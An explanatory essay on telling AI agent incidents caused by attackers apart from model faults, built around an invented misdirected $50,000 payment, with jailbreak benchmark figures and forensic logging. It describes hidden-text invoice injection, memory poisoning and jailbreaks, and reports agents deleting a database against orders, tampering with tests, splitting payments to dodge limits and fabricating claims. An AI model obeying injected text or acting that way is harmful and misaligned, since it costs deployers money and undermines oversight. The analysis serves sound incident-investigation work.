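# Attributing AI incidents to external attackers or to model faults, and who should bear the cost

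## The kinds of failure and the parties involved

Attribution means finding out why an artificial intelligence (AI) system did harm. The possible causes fall into two broad categories. A *malicious input* is text, data or a component that someone supplies to make an AI system do harm. A *model fault* is a harmful act or output that a model produces without any malicious input. Many incidents involve both, but the distinction still matters because it affects who compensates the victim, which insurance policy applies and what the company repairs afterwards. It matters more now that AI systems delete files and send payments, whereas earlier ones mostly produced text for a person to check.

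### One payment with two possible causes

In an invented case, a company runs a payment agent, a program that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them from the company's bank account. On Monday a clerk tells it to pay the week's invoices. One, from a longtime supplier, is for $50,000. The agent sends the money to an account ending in 4471, which does not belong to the supplier.

In one hypothetical case, the tampered invoice, a thief gets into the supplier's email and adds an instruction to the invoice, in white text on a white background, to pay the account ending in 4471 because the supplier has changed banks. A person wouldn't notice the instruction, but the software reads it with the rest of the invoice. In a second case, the ambiguous invoice, nobody has tampered with the document. The supplier's own template prints the current account number at the top and an old one, ending in 4471,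 in the footer, and nothing shows which is current. The bank has since given the old number to another customer. The agent uses the number in the footer.

The bank's record shows the same payer, amount, date and destination whether the transfer was a theft or a mistake. To tell which it was, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the invoice file, the text that reached the model or the name of the account holder.

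Both versions resemble real incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists a cryptocurrency agent that gave away about $441,000 because a token amount was in the wrong unit, with no attacker involved. It also lists a transfer that an attacker obtained through the chatbot Grok with a post in Morse code.

### How such an agent works

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model is only part of the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

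An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and acts on the results. A *tool* is any function the program can call, such as one that opens a file, searches a mailbox or makes a bank transfer. The payment agent works in a loop. The program gives the model the clerk's request and a list of tools, and the model outputs the name of a tool, such as the one that opens the invoice. The program runs that tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the model outputs an order to pay $50,000 to a particular account, and the program sends it to the bank.

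Whoever sets up the agent also writes a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions such as "pay only approved suppliers". According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, the application adds the user's input to this prompt and sends both to the model as a single command. The *context window* is all the text the model has when it decides, including instructions, retrieved documents and tool results. Its size is limited, and an instruction can drop out of it. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant built on the agent software OpenClaw that compacted its context, lost its user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

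Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is data such as documents, web pages and tool results. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on, but nothing inside the model guarantees this. Programmers had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. They solved it by making the database keep commands and data apart. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. The model receives the white text in the tampered invoice in the same form as the clerk's request.

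### Malicious inputs, and who attacks whom

*Prompt injection* is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. It is *indirect* when it arrives in content the system reads, such as an email or a web page (d in the notation above), and *direct* when the attacker types it in the user's place (u). The tampered invoice is an indirect injection. So is David C's example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's scoring software to approve the application. The applicant has no access to the software, but the recruiter was always going to process the CV.

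A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly downloadable models with hazardous requests, written both plainly and as jailbreaks that used role-play and similar techniques. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the jailbreaks. A user with a harmful aim therefore sometimes needs no jailbreak, and an unsafe answer to a jailbreak does not prove that the jailbreak caused it.

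In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who is trying to get past the developer's safety rules. The person harmed is often outside the conversation, like the recipient of a scam email that the model helped write. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a stranger to the user, and the target is the user or the user's employer. This affects who can sensibly be blamed, because a user who jailbreaks a model seeks the forbidden output on purpose, whereas a clerk whose agent is hijacked while paying the week's invoices is doing ordinary work.

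Writers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target (the model's safety training) and an injection by its method (overriding trusted instructions), so the two overlap but neither contains the other. A customer who forces a support bot to recommend a competitor has injected a prompt without breaking a safety rule. A trick question put to a model with no system prompt and no other user to override can only be a jailbreak. But *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes jailbreaking as relying on prompt injection by users. Readers who see "prompt injection" in an incident report therefore cannot assume that the attacker was an outsider.

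*Data poisoning* happens earlier, during training. The attacker contaminates the training examples so that the finished model makes errors. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Researchers added malicious samples at a rate of 8%, and the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. The attacker targets the developer, and the harm falls on people who later use the model. If someone had poisoned the payment agent's model, the agent could have failed that Monday even if every document it read was clean.

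A *malicious component* is a tool, extension or software package that its supplier built to do harm, or that someone altered after the buyer had approved it. The supplier attacks whoever installs it. One that Wang and colleagues tested, a mail server, added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages. A similar add-on to the payment agent could change the account number after the model had produced the right one, in which case the model would have made no error.

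### Model faults

A guide by the same authors for labelling the causes of agent incidents includes four categories that cover most of what people mean when they say the AI itself went wrong.

- **Wrong target.** The agent acts on the wrong database, file path, recipient, account, amount or unit. The ambiguous invoice belongs here, as does the $441,000 wallet transfer.
- **Goal overreach.** The agent pursues its task by leaving its scope, for example by tampering with the tests that check its work. A payment agent that met a $10,000 limit and split the invoice into five transfers would be overreaching.
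- **Disregard of an instruction.** The agent breaks an explicit rule. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, although the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission.
- **Fabrication.** The agent states something false and someone relies on it. A support bot for the coding tool Cursor reportedly invented a login policy, and customers cancelled their subscriptions.

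These categories need tie-breaking rules. Wang and colleagues told their labellers to pick the cause closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as a wrong target even if the task was unclear. By that rule, the ambiguous invoice case counts as the agent's error, although the supplier's template did much to cause it. Another category, unchecked authority, covers cases where the agent did roughly what someone asked but took a serious step that a human process would have held for approval. It applies only when no other cause does, and it implicates whoever set the agent's permissions as much as the model.

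The guide also records the adversary separately from the cause. For the tampered invoice, the cause would be an untrusted instruction and the adversary would be the author of the content. For the ambiguous invoice, the cause would be a wrong target and there would be no adversary. This is better than a single choice between "attack" and "fault" because an investigator can record what the agent did before knowing whether anyone wanted it to do that.

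### The parties and their interests

The *developer* trains and supplies the model. The *deployer* builds the model into a product or puts it to work, and the *user* gives it tasks. In Hoffmann's example, an insurance company offers a customer service chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI is the developer, the insurance company is the deployer, and its customers are the users. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In the payment case, a model company is the developer, the company that owes the $50,000 is the deployer, and the clerk is the user.

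The parties have different interests in how an incident is classified. The developer benefits if it counts as an attack, because it can then argue that a criminal, rather than its model, caused the loss. The deployer can benefit from either label, since an attack may allow a claim on its cyber insurance, while a model fault lets it pursue the developer. An innocent user is safest with an attack by an outsider, which leaves little room to complain that the clerk should have checked the invoice. A user who jailbroke the system would much prefer a model fault.

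The *attacker* also gains from a finding of model fault, because nobody then looks for a thief. The *victim* is whoever bears the loss. Here that is first the company, which still owes its supplier, and then the supplier if the company cannot pay twice. Victims do best when the blame falls on someone who can pay, which is seldom an anonymous attacker. The *insurer's* interest depends on what its policy covers. An insurer that covers cyberattacks saves money if a model fault caused the transfer, and the opposite is true for one that covers AI errors.

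### Earlier lists of intentional and unintentional failures

Engineers sorted computer failures by intent long before language models. Peter Neumann's 1994 list of computer risks, reproduced in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019), puts wilful misuse in the same column as program bugs, wiring flaws, inadvertent mistakes and acts of God. Neumann and Parker's 1989 scheme classified techniques of misuse, a word Scott and Yampolskiy object to because it implies deliberate agency and so misses the many failures that come from oversight. Their own scheme has four grades. A failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, negligent if someone could have, intentional if someone caused it deliberately but without malice, and malicious if someone meant harm. A failure can have more than one grade. They class the stock market "Flash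 Crash" of May 2010, in which trading programs coped badly with a mass of strategically placed trades, as both accidental and malicious.

Later in 2019 Siva Kumar and colleagues, at Microsoft and Harvard, put the two families into one document, with 11 intentional failures and 6 unintended ones. They wanted to give software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary, because they had noticed that lawyers and developers tended to picture every failure as a traditional software attack such as data theft. They judged that 7 of the 11 intentional failures involve no breach of access rules in the usual technical sense. In most of these, the attacker sends queries or data through the same channel as any legitimate user. The tampered invoice also involved no such breach on the company's side, since the thief broke into the supplier's email and never into the payment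 system.

The two 2019 lists classify Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, differently. Tay began posting racist tweets within hours of its release in 2016. Siva Kumar and colleagues give it as an example of poisoning, an intentional failure, while Scott and Yampolskiy classify it as accidental. Neither classification is plainly wrong, because users fed the chatbot abuse and Microsoft had built it so that strangers could train it.

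Harvard Business Review's *The case for AI insurance* asked insurance experts about the same two categories of failure. They expected existing cyber policies to cover breaches of private information and business interruption, but probably not bodily harm, property damage or brand damage. Even a deliberate poisoning attack like the one on Tay could therefore go uncovered if it harmed only the company's reputation.

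Security bodies have meanwhile kept separate lists of attacks. According to the OECD's summary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and includes supply-chain attacks and both forms of prompt injection. Broader surveys still divide risks partly by intent. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, has three categories: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks.

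The most developed intent-based list comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms of harm in more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on press reports, then checked them against a random sample of 200. The intentional mechanisms are harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight (a person was supposed to catch the error and did not), and integration harm (a system works as intended but in a setting it does not suit).

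Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and that several mechanisms can operate at once. Outsiders rarely see enough of a company's decisions to place a borderline case on that spectrum, so the study treats such harm as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. That default is reasonable for research, but an investigator who applied it to the $50,000 payment, with the invoice file already deleted, would record the theft as a mistake.

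## When an attack and a model weakness both cause the harm

The thief who tampered with the invoice needed both text telling the agent to pay the account ending in 4471 and a model that would follow that instruction. If either had been missing, the supplier would have received its $50,000. An investigator who must choose between "attack" and "fault" therefore has to leave out one of the two causes.

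A model's tendency to follow malicious text is a *weakness* rather than a model fault in the strict sense, but the developer or the deployer may still be held responsible for it.

### But-for causes

Courts usually begin with the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* states it as a single question: would the victim have suffered this harm but for the defendant's action? In the tampered invoice case, the malicious text is a but-for cause of the loss, and so is the model's weakness. Lawyers call such factors concurrent causes, because each is necessary and only the two together are enough. British and American courts commonly hold each wrongdoer behind a concurrent cause liable for the whole harm, so neither escapes merely by pointing at the other. (Separate rules about criminals who intervene later can still release an earlier party.)

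The but-for test gives odd results when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose two thieves, unknown to each other, hide the same instruction in the same invoice. If one instruction is removed, the agent still follows the other and misdirects the payment, so neither is a but-for cause. Courts hold both wrongdoers liable anyway. Similarly, if an investigator deletes one suspicious document and the agent makes the same payment again, that does not rule out the document as a cause.

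### The effect of an input on the rate of harm

Language models usually pick each token partly by chance, so an agent may pay a tampered invoice wrongly on one run and correctly on the next. A single rerun cannot settle a but-for question, and investigators have to compare rates instead. The effect of an input A on a harm h is

Pr[h | do(A)] − Pr[h | do(not A)]

The first term is the probability of the harm with the input, and the second is the probability without it. Wang and colleagues use this difference to test whether the cause blamed in a news report produces the harm. They run agents on copies of the incident with and without that cause.

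The do() means the experimenter adds the input or leaves it out, instead of looking up past cases where it happened to be present. Suppose thieves mostly target companies with old payment agents, which misdirect 5% of invoices, tampered or not. Most companies have newer agents, which misdirect 1%. In the payment records, tampered invoices would then go wrong about 5% of the time and clean ones closer to 1%, even if the thieves' text had no effect. Giving the same agent the same invoice with and without the text separates the effect of the text from the effect of the older agent.

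### Two models and one attack

The following invented figures show how often a weak model and a robust model misdirect a payment when the invoice contains malicious text, and when it contains neutral text in the same place.

| | Malicious text | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30% | 1% |
| Robust model | 2% | 1% |

When the company has the weak model and the malicious text arrives, the risk is 30%. Removing the text would lower it to 1%, a reduction of 29 percentage points. Replacing the weak model with the robust one would lower it to 2%, a reduction of 28. These reductions add up to 57 points, but doing both would lower the risk by only 29 points, to 1%. The sum is too large because 28 of the points arise only when the text and the weakness are both present. Either remedy removes those 28 points, so adding the reductions counts them twice. The remaining point is the risk that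 the text adds even with the robust model.

The same problem arises in single incidents. Out of 100 attacked payments, the weak model misdirects 30. On average, at most one of those 30 would also have been misdirected with neutral text, and at most two with the robust model. For a misdirected payment picked at random, the chance that the attack was a but-for cause is therefore at least 29 in 30, and the chance that the weakness was one is at least 28 in 30. A court that asked whether each was "more likely than not" a cause would find that both were.

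One way to avoid the double count is to use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's joint result among its members. Each member's share is the average change in the result when that member joins, taken over every possible joining order. Here the starting point is the robust model with neutral text, at 1%.

If we add the malicious text first, the risk rises by 1 point, and switching to the weak model then raises it by 28. If we switch to the weak model first, the risk does not change, and adding the malicious text then raises it by 29. Averaged over the two orders, the attack adds (1 + 29) / 2 = 15 points and the weakness adds (0 + 28) / 2 = 14, which together make up the full increase of 29.

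*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the same averaging to the steps of an agent's run. The software changes a step, lets the agent continue from there many times, and measures how often the outcome changes. Shah tested it on artificial runs in which two steps jointly caused a failure and a third had no effect. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps that caused the failure and about 0 to the third, for a total of 0.909 where the correct total was 0.91. So it can recover causal contributions, at least in artificial runs where the correct answer is known in advance.

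### Why the arithmetic does not settle blame

The split of 15 to 14 is nearly even because the averaging method halves the 28 joint points. It halves them because it uses no information about who behaved badly, so the split doesn't show that the thief and the developer are about equally to blame. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, use the method to divide legal damages, and they state that the plain version distinguishes wrongdoers only by the damage they caused. A judge who wants the shares to reflect negligence or misconduct has to add weights.

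Ferey and Dehez do limit the judge's discretion. They say nobody should pay less than the damage they would have caused alone, or more than the damage they added to everyone else's. The attack's share in the example is therefore at least 1 of the 29 points, and the judge decides how to divide the other 28 between the attack and the weakness.

The shares also depend on which causes someone lists. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a study of financial agents whose messages can arrive late, twice or never, points out that a causal model with no variable for the infrastructure cannot identify the infrastructure as a cause. The invoice example has a similar gap. Suppose a phone call to the supplier about the new bank details would have stopped every theft, and the company had no rule requiring one. If we add the missing call as a third cause and average again, the attack's share falls by a third, to just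 under 10 points, although the thief did the same thing. The missing call also gets just under 10 points, and the weakness gets just over 9.

People also judge blame by what someone knew and intended. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports general agreement that a definition of moral responsibility needs intention and knowledge as well as causation. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, set out a formula for a single person that covers knowledge and adds cost:

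blame = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the person thought the harm was with the action they took than with some alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost them, and N is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how heavily cost counts. Refraining from theft would have cost a thief nothing extra, so the thief's blame is not reduced. If a robust model would have cost the developer an extra N/2, the developer's blame is halved.

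The developer's beliefs matter even more than cost in this example. The developer does not know which invoices thieves will tamper with. If it expects them to tamper with one in a thousand, the weak model adds only 0.028 percentage points of risk to an average invoice, but that comes to 280 extra misdirected payments over a million invoices. The developer looks almost blameless for one payment but rather careless for the product as a whole, and I do not see anything in the formula that determines which of the two to judge.

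Friedenberg and Halpern allow an investigator to judge people by the beliefs they ought to have had, so a sincere mistake is not necessarily an excuse. People apply the same standard to a drunk driver who sincerely thought it was safe to drive.

### Four tests for drawing the line

Whoever completes a claim form or an incident report still has to name a cause. Four tests can help, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

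The simplest test is whether someone intended harm. It fits the way police and most insurers think, and it separates the tampered invoice from the ambiguous one. But an attacker can intend harm without contributing to it. Suppose the thief's white text is in the file, but the software that converts the invoice drops it, and the agent then pays the wrong account because of the old number in the footer. By this test, the incident is an attack, even though the model never received the thief's text.

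Removing the input and running the agent again would catch that error, since the agent would still pay the wrong account. This second test measures the difference in the formula above. It shows whether the harm depended on the input, but not whether the input was malicious. Removing the old account number from the ambiguous invoice would also prevent the harm, even though there was no attack.

The third test is whether a reasonably robust model would have resisted the same input. If it would have, the model's weakness deserves a good part of the blame; otherwise the attack does. This test comes closest to the question that a developer and a deployer would argue over. It fails when the whole industry is weak, because it would clear every developer when an attack defeats every model on the market, even if they had all skipped the same affordable precaution.

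The last test is whether the input had the authority to give the agent instructions. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several vendors' documents in a ranking. The developer's safety rules come first, followed by the system prompts of the platform and the operator, and then the user's messages. Web pages, uploaded files, tool results and text quoted inside a user's message have no authority. The agent may therefore follow the clerk's instructions about whom to pay, but not instructions in an invoice, however official it looks.

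After an incident, it is hard to establish whether an instruction had authority. In the experiments in *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), text planted in an agent's memory read like legitimate company policy. The agent cited it as a compliance rule in its reasoning and concluded that an account number had to appear in a report. Stored memories have no authority in the vendors' ranking, but the session log did not show that an attacker had written this one. A log-based attribution method wrongly attributed all 64 harmful cases to the model.

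### Hard cases

**A user harmed by their own jailbreak.** Suppose a model refuses to suggest a dose of a prescription drug, but a man persuades it to, takes the dose and ends up in hospital. He meant no harm, so his prompt is not strictly a malicious input, and the intent test classifies the incident as a model fault. That seems unfair to the developer, whose model refused at first. The removal test points to his prompt instead, and so does the authority test, because a user has no authority to override the developer's safety rules.

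Comparison with other models is more helpful here, because the refusal existed partly to protect people like him. Suicide and self-harm is one of the 11 hazards in the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, and in that category the person trying to get past the refusal is often the person at risk. His persistence does little to excuse the developer if comparable models would have kept refusing, but more of the responsibility is his if they would also have complied.

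**Harmless text mistaken for an instruction.** A supplier prints "Send all refunds to the account ending in 4471" at the foot of its invoices, and the agent takes this as an order about the payment. Removing the sentence would prevent the harm, just as removing the thief's text would. Neither text had any authority over the agent, so the model made the same error in both cases and the developer needs to make the same repair. The only difference is that the supplier did not intend to misdirect the agent, which makes this incident a model fault.

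Investigators should not assume there was an attacker just because the harm would not have happened without some piece of text. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 had no attacker. Their collection depends on what people chose to report, so it would miss a theft that nobody noticed, but the imbalance is large.

A user asks for something forbidden and keeps asking all evening until the model complies. None of the messages contains a trick. Deleting any one of them probably wouldn't change the outcome, so no single message is a but-for cause.

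Friedenberg and Halpern discuss a similar problem. A hundred fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each expects enough others to overfish anyway, so each can say his own catch made no difference, even though the group destroyed the stock. Friedenberg and Halpern propose assessing the group first and then dividing the blame. For the conversation, that means removing the whole series of requests at once. A useful comparison would be an equally long conversation about something harmless, with the forbidden request made once at the end. If the model gives in there too, the length of the conversation caused the failure, not the user's persistence.

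**A malicious message written by another AI.** When an AI writes a malicious message, a person's purpose is often easy to identify. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models so that it could fix their weaknesses. But suppose a supplier's sales agent, told only to get invoices paid quickly, invents a message saying that the bank details have changed, and a customer's agent believes it and pays. No human planned a fraud, so nobody meets the intent test. The other three tests work as they would for a message from a person. The customer can accurately say that an outside message deceived its agent, while for the supplier the cause was a model fault in its own agent. The two companies' insurers may well record the event differently.

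### How far current models differ

In the invented example, the weak model failed 15 times as often as the robust one under the same attack. Real differences can be larger. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 with jailbreaks from the same pool of 1,500, using harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject area. The cost figures for the two models that resisted are lower bounds from the research organisation FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

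| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The two models with zeros may still be breakable. Timm and colleagues used only fixed prompts, which do not adapt to the model's answers, and their automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had labelled. They also tested only plain conversations, not agents, so the results are weak evidence of how any of these models would handle a tampered invoice.

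Newer models still differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of a public contest to break 24 models in November 2026. Contestants succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 3% against the first model and 70% against the second. However, contestants chose their own attacks, so the two models did not face exactly the same ones.

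Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with no attacker present. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. For simplicity, the invented example gave both models the same 1% risk with neutral text, but in practice a company that replaces its model may change the risk of model faults as well as the risk from attacks.

The benchmark by Maple and colleagues comes closest to the formula, because it subtracts each model's rate of unsafe answers to plain requests from its rate for jailbreak versions of the same requests. For requests about violent crime, the rate rose by about 15 percentage points from 1.56%. Across all hazards, the three smaller models' rates rose by about 21 points on average. Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests.

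FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 and found nearly the opposite. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. The two tests used different attacks and different requests, which could explain much of the gap. Maple and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as the model failing to understand a disguised request or refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak. Their automated judges also made many errors on jailbroken answers. Whatever the reason, a model's general score is weak evidence about a particular incident, so an investigator has to run the text from that incident on the other models to apply the comparison test properly.

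### When a weakness counts as a fault

If any weakness counted as a fault, developers would be at fault for every successful attack. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but cannot eliminate it. Even the robust model in the example misdirected payments for 2% of the tampered invoices, and a company that had chosen it carefully would have a good defense against most complaints about one of those payments.

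The fair comparison is with a model that resists more attacks and still does the job, not with one that has the lowest possible failure rate. A payment agent could avoid every theft by never paying anyone, but then it wouldn't do its job. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) notes that a model that refused everything would score highest on a test of refusals alone, so its index also counts how often a model answers harmless requests.

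Timm and colleagues propose a floor called the Minimal Standard. A model falls below it if readily available jailbreaks can reliably get it to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, and publicly described defences that several developers already use would have prevented this. This is a sensible starting point because it addresses two of the excuses in Friedenberg and Halpern's account of blame. A developer can hardly say that it couldn't afford a defence its competitors use in their products, although a small company might. It can also hardly say that nobody could have known about an attack that was already public. For example, *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model.

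The same reasoning can apply to the deployer. If a company lets a model read strangers' invoices and send money, and it chose a model known to be easy to fool when a more robust one could have done the work, the company is partly responsible for the weakness. The Minimal Standard does not cover this situation because it concerns jailbreaks, not instructions hidden in invoices. Someone investigating the $50,000 payment would have to run the tampered invoice on other payment agents the company could have bought at the time and compare the results.

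## What runtime logs record and what they leave out

To run the tampered invoice on another payment agent, investigators need the text that the original agent received on Monday. The PDF in the clerk's mailbox may not be enough, because the conversion software could have kept or dropped the white text. Investigators also need to know which version of the model answered and what else was in its context window. A *runtime log*, any record that an AI system makes of its own operation while it runs, may contain all of this or almost none of it.

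### The evidence behind one payment

Investigators of ordinary computer crime start with the evidence that disappears soonest. They copy a machine's memory before its disk, because switching the machine off erases the memory. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a similar *order of volatility* for AI systems, with nine layers. The table applies it to the $50,000 payment, assuming the company runs the agent itself and rents the model from the developer over the internet.

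| Evidence | What it holds in the payment case | How fast it disappears | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the chips running the model | The model's internal calculations as it read the invoice | During the request or soon after | Developer, and in practice usually nobody |
| Context window | The system prompt, the clerk's request and the invoice text as the model received them | When the request ends, unless software saves it | Company or developer, if either saved it |
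| Messages in transit | The payment order and the bank's reply | At once, unless someone was capturing the traffic | Company |
| Memory of the computer running the agent | The agent program's current state | When the program stops or reuses the memory | Company |
| Serving logs | Requests, responses and which model handled them | Lasts until deletion, if logging was on | Company and developer, each for its own side |
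| Document store | Invoices and supplier records the agent can search | Changes with every edit | Company |
| Tool-call records and agent memory | The agent's actions in order, and notes from earlier weeks | Lasts if the software saves it, though the memory keeps changing | Company |
| Model weights | The trained numbers that make up the version that ran | Stable, until the developer retires the version | Developer |
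| Training data | The examples behind the model and records of their origin | Slowest of all | Developer |

The chip memory would be the most direct evidence of what the model did with the invoice. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider recovering it largely aspirational, because someone would usually need to have set up the recording before the incident.

The context window is the best evidence of whether the agent paid the wrong account because of a tampered invoice or an ambiguous one. The tampered invoice includes a sentence about the supplier changing banks, while the ambiguous one lists two account numbers without explanation. In both cases, the tool-call record shows only that the agent opened an invoice and then ordered a payment to the account ending in 4471. A company that logs only tool calls therefore has little evidence for telling theft from a mistake.

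People keep using the document store after the incident, so a copy made on Thursday may lack an invoice that a clerk replaced on Wednesday.

### What each party can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigators by what they can access. An investigator with *white-box access* has the model's weights, training data and training process. *Grey-box access* covers a deployed system's logs, prompts, document store and tool-call records, but not the model's internals. An investigator with *black-box access* sees only inputs and outputs. Many real investigators have a mixture, such as logs without the system prompt.

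Dehghantanha and Homayoun's main claim is that the most telling evidence is often the hardest for the harmed party to obtain. Short-lived evidence survives only if someone arranged to record it beforehand. Long-lived evidence, such as the weights and training data, usually stays with the developer, and an outsider needs the developer's cooperation or a court order to see it. They base this claim on how companies build and rent out these systems, and have not tested their framework on a body of real investigations.

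The claim is strongest for data poisoning, where the proof is in the training data. It is weaker for the tampered invoice, because the key evidence there is the context window, which the company that lost the money could itself have saved.

They illustrate the claim with an invented financial advisory firm. Its AI assistant, built on another company's model, can search a document store and carry out transactions that pass certain policy checks. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes a transaction nobody authorised. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data (the examples used in a model's later, more specialised training), a corrupted entry in the document store, a prompt injection, a model update or a weakness in the transaction checks.

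The developer has white-box access and traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade as a high-confidence conclusion. The advisory firm, as deployer, has grey-box access. It finds that the suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that the policy checks ran as configured. These results support a medium-confidence finding.

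The regulator starts with transcripts and the version name the developer reported, and later learns that the developer has already updated the model. The regulator can build a substitute model to show that the harmful behaviour was systematic. But it cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in its input, so it has low confidence in its conclusion.

These grades describe access, which does not guarantee a reliable answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The developer also has a stake in the result. Here it found fault with its own training data, which makes its finding easier to believe. If it had reported that the data was clean, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked.

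### The "benign but harmful" hypothesis

A null hypothesis is the explanation that an investigator keeps until there is evidence against it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include one in their list of causes. They call it *benign but harmful* behaviour, in which the model worked as built and nobody attacked it, but its output still did harm. The ambiguous invoice fits this description. The hypothesis is meant to keep investigators from treating every incident as an attack, which is sensible because most of the real-world incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection had no attacker.

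Investigators can safely presume a model fault only when traces of an attack would have survived. If the company never saved the context window, a search for malicious text will find nothing whether or not there was any. An attacker may also have chosen a method that leaves few traces. The accurate finding is then "unknown", and recording a model fault would let any attacker benefit from the company's poor logging.

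### Proving which model version ran

The regulator in the example could not examine the model that had done the harm, because the developer had changed it. A company that rents a model cannot keep a copy to examine years later, as a police laboratory can with a hard disk, and the developer may update or retire the model without telling anyone.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving setup that produced it. They do not specify a mechanism. In the payment case, the developer might attach to each response a signed receipt identifying the exact version. The receipt could also help with an insurance claim.

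With such receipts, a company that tests the model in December could prove that the version it tested is not the one that ran in November. Testing the November version would still require the developer to keep the old weights and let someone run them.

### A wrong report with three possible causes

GPT-Researcher is an open-source program that searches the web and a user's documents and then writes a report. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which one of the program's reports contained incorrect information, although its other reports were fine. The analyst had the report, a description of how the user ran the program, the source code and a *trajectory log*, a runtime log that lists an agent's observations and actions in order.

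The model might have hallucinated, meaning it made something up. Or someone might have manipulated the web pages it read or poisoned the knowledge base, the collection of documents that the program searches alongside the web.

The log contained the user's question ("Is Nvidia stock price going up?"), the research plan, the addresses of the pages visited and the requests to OpenAI's servers. Cai and colleagues report that this was enough to rule out hallucination and manipulated pages, which left the knowledge base as the remaining explanation. An opposing lawyer would challenge this reasoning, because the log lines in the paper give a page's address but not its text, and show that a request to the model succeeded but not what the request contained. An investigator would want the page text and the request contents before telling a court that the model had not hallucinated.

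The log was much less useful for finding where the poisoned text had entered the program. Cai and colleagues call the function call (an instruction that runs a particular piece of code) that first brought in the malicious content the *compromise entry point*. A trajectory log records the agent's activity in broad steps, such as searching a knowledge base. One step can involve many function calls, and the log did not list them.

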